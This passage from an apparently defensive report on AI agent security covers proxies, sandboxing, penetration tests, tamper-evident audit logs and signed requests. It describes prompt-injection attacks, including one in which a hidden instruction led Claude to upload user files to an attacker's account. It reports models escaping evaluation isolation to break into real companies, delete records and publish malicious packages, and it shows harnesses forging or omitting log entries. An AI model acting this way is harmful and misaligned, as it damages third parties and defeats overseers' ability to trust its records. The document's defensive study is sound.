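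However, it could still ask the proxy to order a different lamp, so the proxy has to check what a request does as well as where it goes. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Cowork. The proxy allowed all traffic to Anthropic's own service because that destination was on the approved list, and Cowork needs the service to function. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the same service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

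Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It concluded that approving a domain in effect grants access to every function available there. It also noted that the proxy it wrote itself had failed while the established components had not, which is a reason to keep custom proxies simple and test them thoroughly.

### Two penetration tests

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary products in 2025. One product read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. The other let customers build their own agents, including tools with custom code. In both tests, the testers ran their own commands on the computers that hosted the agents.

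To attack the GitHub assistant, someone only needed to be able to file a bug report. The assistant started work when a project owner tagged a report, and its developers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. But a report can contain instructions that the model receives and the owner can't see on the page. The developers also had a list of approved commands, but some of these had lesser-known features that could run other programs, so the list allowed much more than the developers intended.

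The containers did little to limit the damage. Both allowed connections to outside servers. The GitHub assistant's container could reach storage that held copies of other projects' code. The agent-building platform exposed certificates and details of internal services to intruders, and files from one session remained available in later ones. In one test on that platform, the model identified some code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

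The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed that their cloud infrastructure was secure because it already hosted ordinary applications. The infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm, since the malicious commands came from a trusted internal service. Nearly all the weaknesses had conventional remedies, but the setup that had worked for ordinary software was inadequate for the assistant. Both findings are relevant to the dispute over extending established controls to agents.

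Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents' code under accounts with few privileges, blocking outbound connections except to named addresses, and removing leftover secrets and unnecessary tools. They also recommend basing access decisions on the user, the data and the task, checking inputs and outputs, and keeping better logs of what the agent does. The study covers only two products and doesn't measure how well the recommendations work, but it does show that knowing an agent runs in a container reveals little about what it can reach.

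### Checking the object instead of the name

Even a well-configured sandbox can apply a rule to the wrong object. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that many attacks on coding agents exploit a gap between a name and the object it refers to. For example, if a file called "notes" is a link to a password file, a check may approve the name "notes" and the operating system will then open the password file.

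The same gap appears elsewhere. An approved program can behave differently when run with unusual options. A harmless-looking folder may contain a file that an editor runs outside the agent's sandbox when someone opens the folder. A person may approve access to one file, and the agent may then make that file's name point to a different file. These problems are decades old, but a hijacked agent can create the misleading names itself.

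Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the agent in a sandbox where it can't read its own working files, start other programs or use the network. It has to send a signed request to a broker, a trusted program outside. The broker then works through these steps:

1. It verifies who sent the request.
2. It works out which file, program or address the request would really use.
3. It applies the rules to that object and, if they require it, holds the request for a person.
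4. It carries out the action, checking for files that the object is still the one it approved.
5. It records the result.

The reviewer would see a request to read the password file, not "notes". The approval works once and only for that object. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox built from the same rules.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, assuming that a prompt injection had already succeeded, and separately tested ordinary work.

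| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Single operations completed, of 46 | Longer workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| List of approved actions | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The list plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

ZTAC blocked 58 attacks outright and held another 14, which would fail only if a reviewer refused them. The two that succeeded disguised a secret and sent it to an approved address. The suite also included reconstructions of ten publicly disclosed incidents. The list and command sandbox together stopped four of them, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. ZTAC added about 4 milliseconds to each request. The larger drawback is that it doesn't let programs start other programs, which many software builds require.

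The comparison somewhat favours ZTAC. Eleven of the attacks targeted request signing or approvals, which the simpler arrangements lacked, so they were bound to fail against those. Commey also designed both the attacks and the defence, ran the tests on one small project on a Mac, and imitated commercial sandboxes instead of testing them. Building the attacks exposed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them confusions between names and objects. Commey fixed them but reports that extending the suite kept exposing more. The results are good evidence that checking the object helps, though two in 74 shouldn't be read as a failure rate.

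### When test environments reached real systems

AI developers test how well their models can hack, and they rely on isolation to keep the hacking inside the test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their isolation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*).

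Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models had attacked real organisations without having to break out of their test environments. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

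Anthropic later found a fourth case. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes them as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
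- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were reckless in pursuing their task. It still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

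The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic and Irregular only learned in July that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Two of the affected organisations hadn't detected the intrusions. OpenAI (2026) reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular also let an OpenAI model attack a real website. Everyone involved had strong reasons to care about isolation and the expertise to check it, so an ordinary company shouldn't assume that its sandbox is closed just because its settings indicate that it is.

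Telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't restrict what it can reach, and in these cases it may have made real systems look simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence. The company now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. The sandbox should be able to connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should be kept outside the sandbox.

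A company could run a simpler check on the office assistant, using a script inside the sandbox that tries to open an outside website, read the payroll folder and find a stored key. All three attempts should fail, but that would show only that the routes the script tried are blocked. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the settings.

Such a check would probably not have prevented OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The sandbox's main opening was Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, one agent tried to reach the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, where agents had found a previously unknown vulnerability. Agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

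OpenAI had earlier warnings. Artifactory also held the message board described above, which agents had been using since May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the evaluation responsible but advised that it didn't need to stop. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July after an outage, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The escape began the next day, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

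These models had instructions to hack and ran without their usual safeguards, so an assistant ordering lamps is much less likely to behave this way. But an ordinary installation could have the same escape route, since many sandboxes need a shared service to be useful.

### What isolation can't do for an agent with live accounts

Isolation works best when the agent can do its job with copies of files and no outside connections. If the office assistant needs to send email, read customer records or make payments, the company has to allow that access from inside the sandbox, and an attacker who hijacks the assistant can use the same access.

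Pirch and colleagues found this pattern in their tests of four OpenClaw-style agents. All five attacks aimed at sandboxing succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, stopped all five, and the other two agents stopped four each. Yet all four agents sent unauthorised messages and let one user obtain another's data. Their sandboxes did not restrict sending messages or handling several users' conversations, which were part of the agents' normal work.

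A sandbox can prevent the assistant's scripts from finding the company's payment key, but it can't detect a fake invoice. It also can't stop the assistant from using an approved connection to delete a record in an outside customer database, because the sandbox only confines what runs on the assistant's own computer.

Commey proposes giving no agent both private data and a way to send it out, the dangerous pair described in the previous section. The company could use one agent that reads client files but has no network access, and another that sends email but can't read the files. However, if the second agent sends whatever the first one writes, client data can still get out. A person or a strict filter would have to check what passes between them, and the task-scoped permissions from that section would still have to limit what each agent can do.

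### How ready isolation is

Isolation passes the first and third tests of readiness easily. Operating systems include the basic tools, Anthropic has published its sandbox program as open source, and agents in containers and virtual machines already do real work for many users.

Shared formats are weaker. Commey's file rules rely on a macOS feature, and the nearest Linux equivalent can't block individual files inside an allowed folder, so the same policy would need a different design on Linux. Buyers also have trouble comparing products. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, complains that sandboxing products are seldom thoroughly documented, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

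On the fourth test, skilled attackers have been trying to break established virtual machines and kernel restrictions for years, and Anthropic says both have been dependable in its products. OpenAI's experience suggests that this record may not hold. Before the escape through Artifactory, two agents had independently gained full control of the virtual machine containing their sandbox. Bengio and colleagues still list confining agents to controlled environments as a research priority.

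Companies can deploy isolation now to keep an agent's code away from particular files, keys and addresses, provided they test their own installations. There is much less evidence that isolation can contain a highly capable model that is actively trying to escape. Object-bound confinement is still early-stage as a complete system, because Commey tested a prototype with scripted requests rather than a working agent. But parts of the idea are ready to use. For example, Anthropic already advises developers to find out where a file link leads before checking whether the agent may open it.

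## Signed audit trails: what a log can prove

If the office assistant does something harmful that its permissions and sandbox allow, the company will need an audit trail to find out what happened. Vendors often describe their audit trails as signed, immutable or tamper-proof. These terms only describe what can happen to an entry after the agent's software has written it. The entry may still be false, and the log may not include everything the agent did.

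### What an entry needs to contain

To reconstruct the lamp order, an investigator would need roughly the following:

| Field | Entry for the lamp order |
|---|---|
| Agent | The office assistant, under its own identity |
| User | The employee who asked for the lamp |
| Authority | A permission for one order of up to $100, and the server that issued it |
| Tool | The company's purchasing system |
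| Arguments | One desk lamp, $95, to the office address |
| Result | Order accepted, with the shop's order number |
| Time | 10:02:15 on 4 March |
| Versions | The model, its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the purchasing rules |

Without the arguments, an order to the office and an order to the stranger's house would produce the same log entry. The versions matter because the company may have changed the model or its instructions since March. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical.

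Under compliance guidance surveyed in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the log should also record the sensitivity of any data the agent used, and the software should write each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing the record at the end of the task. When one agent passes work to another, the entries end up in several logs, so they need a shared reference number that lets an investigator match them.

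The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft on agent identity that sets a minimum. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July version, requires seven items:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the requested action, and whether the system allowed it
- the time and a reference number
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
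- any later revocation or remedy, and its cause

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (October 2026), Zhao examined the September version that replaced this draft and found a serious omission. Its minimum fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A company could therefore meet the minimum with an entry showing that the assistant sent an email, but not to whom. The July list also omits the result and the versions. It was written mainly with authorisation in mind, which may explain the gaps, and the text can still change.

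### Stored reasoning and private data

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can store that text too. Reading it is often the quickest way to understand a failure. If the assistant forwarded the invoices, its reasoning might mention an instruction in an email about lighting, which would lead the investigator to the stranger's message.

An agent's stored reasoning is more output from the same model. It may leave out what influenced an action, or give a sensible explanation that had little to do with it. An agent's own account can also be wrong, as when a Replit agent told its user that a deleted database was unrecoverable when it wasn't. A log of the reasoning proves that the model produced those words, but an investigator has to compare them with records of the agent's actions to see whether they match what it did.

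Readers of logs seem to be bad at telling an agent's own claims from evidence with outside support. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on records of coding agents' runs. The models had to identify what went wrong, quote their evidence, and say whether each quotation rested on anything besides the agent's own words. They named the fault correctly in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, so the records were useful. However, all three overestimated how much of their evidence had outside support, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. These gaps were measured against a lenient standard, which counted tool output as outside support even though the harness itself had recorded it.

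A log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions is also sensitive. The office assistant's log would contain emails, client names, prices and perhaps a password sent to a colleague. Anyone who can read the log can read much of what the assistant has read, even without access to the original mailbox. An investigator who asks another AI model to summarise the log may also expose that model to the stranger's hidden instruction.

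A company can reduce the problem by storing less. For example, the log can hold an attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, instead of the attachment itself. This works less well for guessable data, because someone with the hash of a salary could hash every plausible salary until one matched, unless the software had mixed in a secret random value.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the private contents of log entries and erases them after a set period. The rest of each entry stays, including its fingerprint and the decision, so an auditor can still check that the log is unbroken. A company can prove that its assistant sent an email at 10:02 and that the system allowed it, but nobody can recover the email from the log.

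### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain. Let e(i) be entry number i, and let h(i) be the hash stored with it. Each hash depends on the previous hash as well as on the new entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length fingerprint, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. A good hash function makes it impractical to find two different texts with the same fingerprint. To check the log, an auditor starts from h(0), recomputes every hash and looks for the first one that doesn't match the recorded value.

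A toy version shows how this works. Suppose a number represents each entry, and H(a, b) is the last two digits of 7a + b. This would be useless for security, since anyone could find another entry with the same result, but it chains in the same way as a real hash function. The office assistant's log for the morning might contain five entries, starting from h(0) = 0:

| i | What the assistant did | e(i) | 7 × h(i−1) + e(i) | h(i) |
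|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the user's mail | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | Ordered a lamp for $95 | 95 | 193 | 93 |
| 3 | Added a row to the budget sheet | 31 | 682 | 82 |
| 4 | Emailed the invoices to an outside address | 62 | 636 | 36 |
| 5 | Told the user that the order was complete | 9 | 261 | 61 |

The last hash, 61, depends on all five entries.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the log. The signer uses a private key to sign each hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A checkpoint is another party's copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, in this case (5, 61). The company could send its auditor a new checkpoint every hour.

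The outside party can also be a public service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several, including trusted timestamps under the internet standard RFC 3161 and systems that record hashes on a blockchain. A blockchain isn't essential, as long as whoever might want to change the log can't also change the checkpoint. Only the hash has to leave the company, so the emails can stay private.

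### Four ways the log can be wrong

Suppose someone tries to hide the email with the invoices by changing entry 4 to show a supplier's address, which changes the entry's number from 62 to 27. The auditor computes 7 × 82 + 27 = 601 and keeps the last two digits, 01. The stored hash is 36, so the mismatch reveals the change.

A more careful forger would replace 36 with 01 and then recompute entry 5 as 7 × 1 + 9 = 16, which makes the whole chain consistent. If the forger doesn't have the private key, the signatures on the two new hashes won't verify. The auditor's checkpoint would also reveal the change, because the log now ends in 16 and the checkpoint has 61.

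Cutting off the end of the log is easier. If someone deletes entries 4 and 5, the remaining log ends at 82, and all three hashes are correct and all three signatures are genuine. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, every prefix of a valid chain is a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that was always short. The checkpoint (5, 61) exposes the loss. But if the auditor's latest checkpoint is (3, 82), from before the invoices left, it matches the shortened log. With hourly checkpoints, an intruder could remove up to an hour of entries without contradicting any checkpoint. The auditor should also investigate when an expected checkpoint doesn't arrive.

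None of these mechanisms helps if the harness never records the email. The log then has four entries, and the last hash is 7 × 82 + 9 = 583, shortened to 83. The chain is correct, the signatures verify, and the auditor receives (4, 83), which also matches. The sequence numbers run from 1 to 4 without a gap because the missing event never had a number. To find the email, somebody would have to check another record, such as the mail gateway's log.

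In the last case, somebody hijacks the agent's software, which holds the signing key. The hijacker can change entry 4, recompute the chain and sign the new hashes with the real key. The forged log then passes every check unless there is a checkpoint from before the change to compare it with. Moving the key to a separate signing service stops the hijacker from re-signing old entries at will, but the service may still sign a false new entry.

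| What happened | Hash chain reveals it? | Signatures reveal it? | Auditor's checkpoint reveals it? | Mail gateway's log reveals it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered entry 4 only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone altered entry 4 and recomputed the later hashes | No | Yes, if the forger lacks the key | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cut off entries 4 and 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes for the email, but no for the message to the user |
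| The harness never recorded entry 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| The agent's software held the key, altered entry 4 and re-signed the log | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The checkpoint column assumes that the auditor received a checkpoint after the last entry and before anyone changed the log.

Dai and colleagues tested what happens when an agent writes false records, using aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's own record and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

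Omissions also happen without bad intent. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This did little harm because the rejected calls never ran, but the records looked complete when they weren't.

### Why an agent shouldn't control its own record

In a patching scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider gets an agent to delete the firewall logs, which is possible because the agent's permissions cover the whole file system. If the agent's own log were on the same disk, the agent could delete the record of that deletion too.

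With a hash chain and an outside checkpoint, the company could have proved that firewall log entries were missing, but it couldn't have recovered them from the hashes. A tamper-evident log therefore also needs a copy that the agent can't delete.

The agencies recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The harness still needs a way to submit entries, so a separate logging service can accept new entries while offering no function to edit or remove old ones, which is conventional practice. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue already includes a control, AU-9, that covers the unauthorised modification and deletion of audit information.

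How far to separate the log depends on who needs to trust it. If the company is investigating its own hijacked assistant, it may be enough that the assistant couldn't reach the log. A customer in a dispute with the company has to consider that one of the company's administrators may have changed the record. *BioFirewall* acknowledges this weakness in its own log, because the same administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. Its hash chain can detect accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but an administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain.

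An individual proposal to the IETF would go further by having an independent party keep evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. It also requires omissions to be detectable, which is harder to achieve.

### What it takes to support a claim of completeness

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao asks what evidence would settle six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. One of them is that the company's logs are complete and tamper-proof. For this claim, an auditor needs two kinds of evidence:

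1. The hash chain and signatures must verify against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds.
2. The auditor must compare the log with a record that the agent does not write.

With both, the company could support a limited claim, for example that nobody changed the March entries after the checkpoint and that the log contains every email the gateway delivered for the assistant. The auditor still can't conclude that the log is tamper-proof, because these mechanisms reveal changes but don't prevent them. The auditor also can't rule out events that neither record covers.

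Zhao's general rule is that a claim can be checked only if the company has fixed four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict on whether every action met a policy can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

A hypothetical case shows why the last verdict is needed. A firm says that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent in March. Each email must have an approval on the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor has logs from the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway.

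One email had a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no matching approval in the authorisation server's log. If that log is complete, the email contradicts the claim. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a click under the user's account, which doesn't satisfy the firm's policy.

For another email, the server's log for the hour in question was lost in a storage migration. The auditor can't tell whether the email was approved, so that question is undecidable, and the loss of the log is a separate failing.

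Finally, the agent's signed log verified and listed three emails, but the gateway had delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed its log entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao leaves this email undecidable too. If the agent had its own account, or the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably determine whether the agent sent it.

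Zhao also proves that no amount of signing can fill this gap. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent an unapproved third email and left it out. The log, signatures and checkpoints are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict. "Supported" is wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" is wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

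The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. The assumption about invention is generous, because the harness in Dai and colleagues' experiment fabricated entries when the researchers told it to. A log is even weaker if its harness can invent entries. Zhao's paper doesn't include a trial of the method on real agents.

### How well a second record works

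Dai and colleagues built a second record for coding agents and measured what it could be used to find. However a harness behaves, it has to call the model and act on its surroundings. The researchers therefore put one logger between the harness and the model, and another in the sandbox to record every process and every changed file. The harness couldn't write to this second record.

A program then compared the two records. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record were inventions or alterations.

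In the fairest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with a model they hadn't used before. The program found 64 of the 66 alterations they made to copies of the records. On the 84 unaltered records, the search for inventions raised no false alarms, and the search for omissions flagged 15, all because SWE-agent really had dropped some calls.

By comparison, people and AI models did badly when they had only the record. In an earlier set of 115 altered records, panels of human readers flagged 37 per cent, along with 10 per cent of the originals. The most accurate AI model flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the originals. Reading a log carefully is therefore a poor way to tell whether somebody has edited it.

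The researchers also tested an adaptive attack by giving a model the comparison rules and the ledger and asking it to add false entries that the program would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text, but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the program fixed this, and the model then failed in 50 attempts even though it knew about the change. But the stricter program also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

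In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached the model or the ledger of messages sent to it, so the ledger contained the same false result. The sandbox's log still had the failed test's exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. This is a good reason to record effects as well as conversations.

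These results are encouraging but come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The rules also need adjusting for each harness. On an earlier set of records, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had chosen beforehand, and only 1 after they added more. As stored, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, and its contents were just as sensitive.

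Many of the office assistant's important effects happen on other companies' computers, where a sandbox's log can't record them. The mail gateway, the bank and the shop would have to supply the second record. Many of these records already exist, so the company may need little more than a program that checks the assistant's emails and purchases against them each day. Reading a document leaves no such record unless the file server logs it.

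### What EU law requires

The logging duty in the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the law classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the product goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

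This duty probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that orders lamps. It might apply if the company used the same assistant to screen job applicants, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as machinery.

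Once the duty applies, providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change the period.

Article 12 is much less specific than the field list above. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. The article doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or independent records. A company's logs could therefore satisfy it but be unable to prove whether a person approved every email.

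*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the logs companies usually keep of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the article when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures in such work come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from supervision that was only nominal, and these logs don't capture either. This is one interpretation of Article 12, which nobody has yet had to comply with. Technical standards should make the requirement more precise, and Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by the end of August.

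### Keeping signatures valid for years

Some logs have to last much longer than six months. If a supplier disputes a 2026 contract in 2036, the log's signatures will help only if nobody could have forged them by then. Once the signature algorithm is broken, an investigator can't tell a genuine 2026 signature from a backdated fake.

A company can deal with this by renewing the evidence before the old algorithm fails:

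1. It verifies the old log and signatures while they are still reliable.
2. It computes a new hash over the original entries, the old signatures and the public keys, using a current hash function.
3. An outside service adds the date and signs the new hash with a current algorithm.
4. The company keeps the old and new evidence together, and repeats the process when necessary.

The company has to add the new signature before the log is in doubt, because a later signature proves only that the log existed on the day it was signed again. The company also has to compute the new hash from the original entries. If it signed the old hashes instead, any weakness in the old hash function would remain.

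A checkpoint gives some extra protection against someone who can forge signatures. If the auditor kept a copy of the log's last hash, the forger can't produce a different log that matches it without also breaking the hash function or altering the auditor's copy.

A company may not know in advance which algorithm it will have to replace. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but named no algorithms. A sensible first step is to list the algorithm and key used to sign each log, so the company knows what to renew.

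### How ready audit trails are

Writing a log, showing that nobody has changed it and showing that it is complete are at different stages.

| Test | Logging | Tamper evidence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working implementations exist | Yes | Yes, from long-established components | Partly: gateways keep their own logs, and Dai and colleagues published a research system |
| A standard or shared format exists | Drafts only for agents | Yes for timestamps, but no settled format for agents' logs | No |
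| In use in live systems | Yes, though the quality varies | Yes for logs in general, but less common for agents | Rarely: none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record outsiders can check |
| Measured against adaptive attackers | Readers often miss careful alterations | The method's limits are well understood, but each installation needs testing | One small study of coding agents |

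Organisations can deploy logging now, although it can be expensive. The six agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and repeated context produce very large logs whose useful parts are hard to find. An organisation that can't store everything should keep the fields for consequential actions and shorten the rest. Monitoring those logs in real time for signs of an attack is a separate, less mature control.

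Tamper evidence can also be deployed now, but it shows only whether anyone has changed the entries since an outside party received a checkpoint. Products that offer only a hash chain on the operator's own server support a weaker claim. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines a hash chain with checkpoints on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does.

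Companies can now check whether a log is complete for actions that must pass through a gateway the agent can't avoid or alter, by comparing the agent's log with the gateway's. Checking completeness for an agent's other actions is still early-stage. Even a good gateway may lose entries when it is busy, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* treats completeness under real load as an open question.

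A company can test its own audit trail on a small scale. After the office assistant sends 20 emails, the company could delete one entry from a copy of the log, cut the last two entries from another copy, re-sign both copies and ask the auditor to find what is missing. Zhao proposes a similar trial and would also count how often the auditor reports a violation that never happened.

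## Attestation: what can be verified about a running agent

Even a complete log can't show whether the software that wrote it was the version the company approved. Someone could replace the office assistant's harness with a modified copy that uses the same account and writes the same kind of entries. Attestation can expose this swap because its signed evidence would describe the modified copy.

People also use "attested", "verified" and "signed" more loosely, for at least four claims:

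| Claim | What it would mean for the lamp order | Basis of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The request came from a known agent | The order came from the service it names, not an impostor | A key that the service's operator holds |
| The tool is the approved version | The assistant's price-comparison tool hasn't changed since the company reviewed it | A hash and the publisher's signature |
| The code is running in protected hardware | The approved harness is running, unmodified, in a trusted execution environment | A key inside the processor |
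| The output came from a stated model | The provider used the model the company pays for | Protected hardware, or a signal from the model's internal computation |

Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, the shop could receive a correctly signed order from an assistant whose harness someone had modified.

### Signed web requests

Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by the name they send or by their network address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that anyone can copy the name. Addresses rented from a cloud platform do little to identify the tenant, and dedicated ones are expensive. Their draft, written for an IETF working group, has the agent's operator sign each request instead. It builds on RFC 9421, an existing web standard for signing parts of a message, and works as follows:

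1. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs chosen parts of each request, and includes the address of the public key and an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The website decides whether to allow, limit or block that operator's traffic.

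ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, was an early user of signed requests. Willison captured one of its requests in August 2025. The signature covered the website's name, the type of request, the path of the page and the address of OpenAI's keys. It was valid for one hour and included a nonce, a one-time value that a website can remember and reject if it is sent again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same method for a newer product, and lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as companies that check the signatures automatically for their customers.

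If a similar agent ordered the lamp, the quantity and delivery address would normally be in the body of the request, which the signature Willison captured did not cover. A compromised proxy handling the request could change the address without invalidating the signature. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that checks ChatGPT's signatures, lists tampering and replay among the threats it wants to prevent. Checking the signature prevents tampering only with the parts of the request that the signature covers, and it prevents replay within the hour only if the website records used nonces.

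An agent can protect the request body by signing a hash of it, but the draft doesn't require this. The signature has to cover only the website's name and technical details such as the expiry time. Anyone who obtained a request signed this way could reuse its signature on the same website to request a different page or place a different order until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Their draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the operator can only stop publishing it and wait for websites to refresh their copies.

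A valid signature proves that somebody with the operator's key signed those parts of the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the order. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, therefore also judges conduct. According to its *Verified bots*, a bot or agent must identify itself honestly and behave well, for example by obeying a website's crawling rules and keeping its request rate reasonable.

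Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines "signed agents" as agents that end users generally direct, on a platform that signs their requests. A shop that receives an order from a signed agent can tell which platform sent it, but not which user asked for it or whether a stranger's email prompted it. A delegation token could identify the user. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a signed request may not involve a model at all.

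Few agents sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 agents to do so, while six explicitly imitated a person using the Chrome browser. A website can't infer anything from a missing signature, and *FP-Agent* (2026) describes voluntary signing as ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves.

Anthropic told NIST that developers will have a reason to hide their agents if identifying them mainly makes them easier to block or charge. Anthropic runs agents and would benefit from open access, but its concern has some independent support. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured how websites treat agents and found that denial was the most common treatment and that a few intermediaries enforced it for many sites. The paper still recommends signed requests, because they would let small operators prove their identity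 without owning network addresses.

### Signed packages and tools that change after approval

Package signing is older and simpler. The publisher computes a hash of the package and signs it. Before installing the package, the company's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The company can also pin the approved version, so that its software refuses any other version until someone has reviewed that version.

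Sigstore is widely used to sign ordinary software, but signing is newer for agents' skills. In March, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) listed a Sigstore-like protocol for skills as future work. In November, *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) cited NVIDIA's instructions for verifying signed skills.

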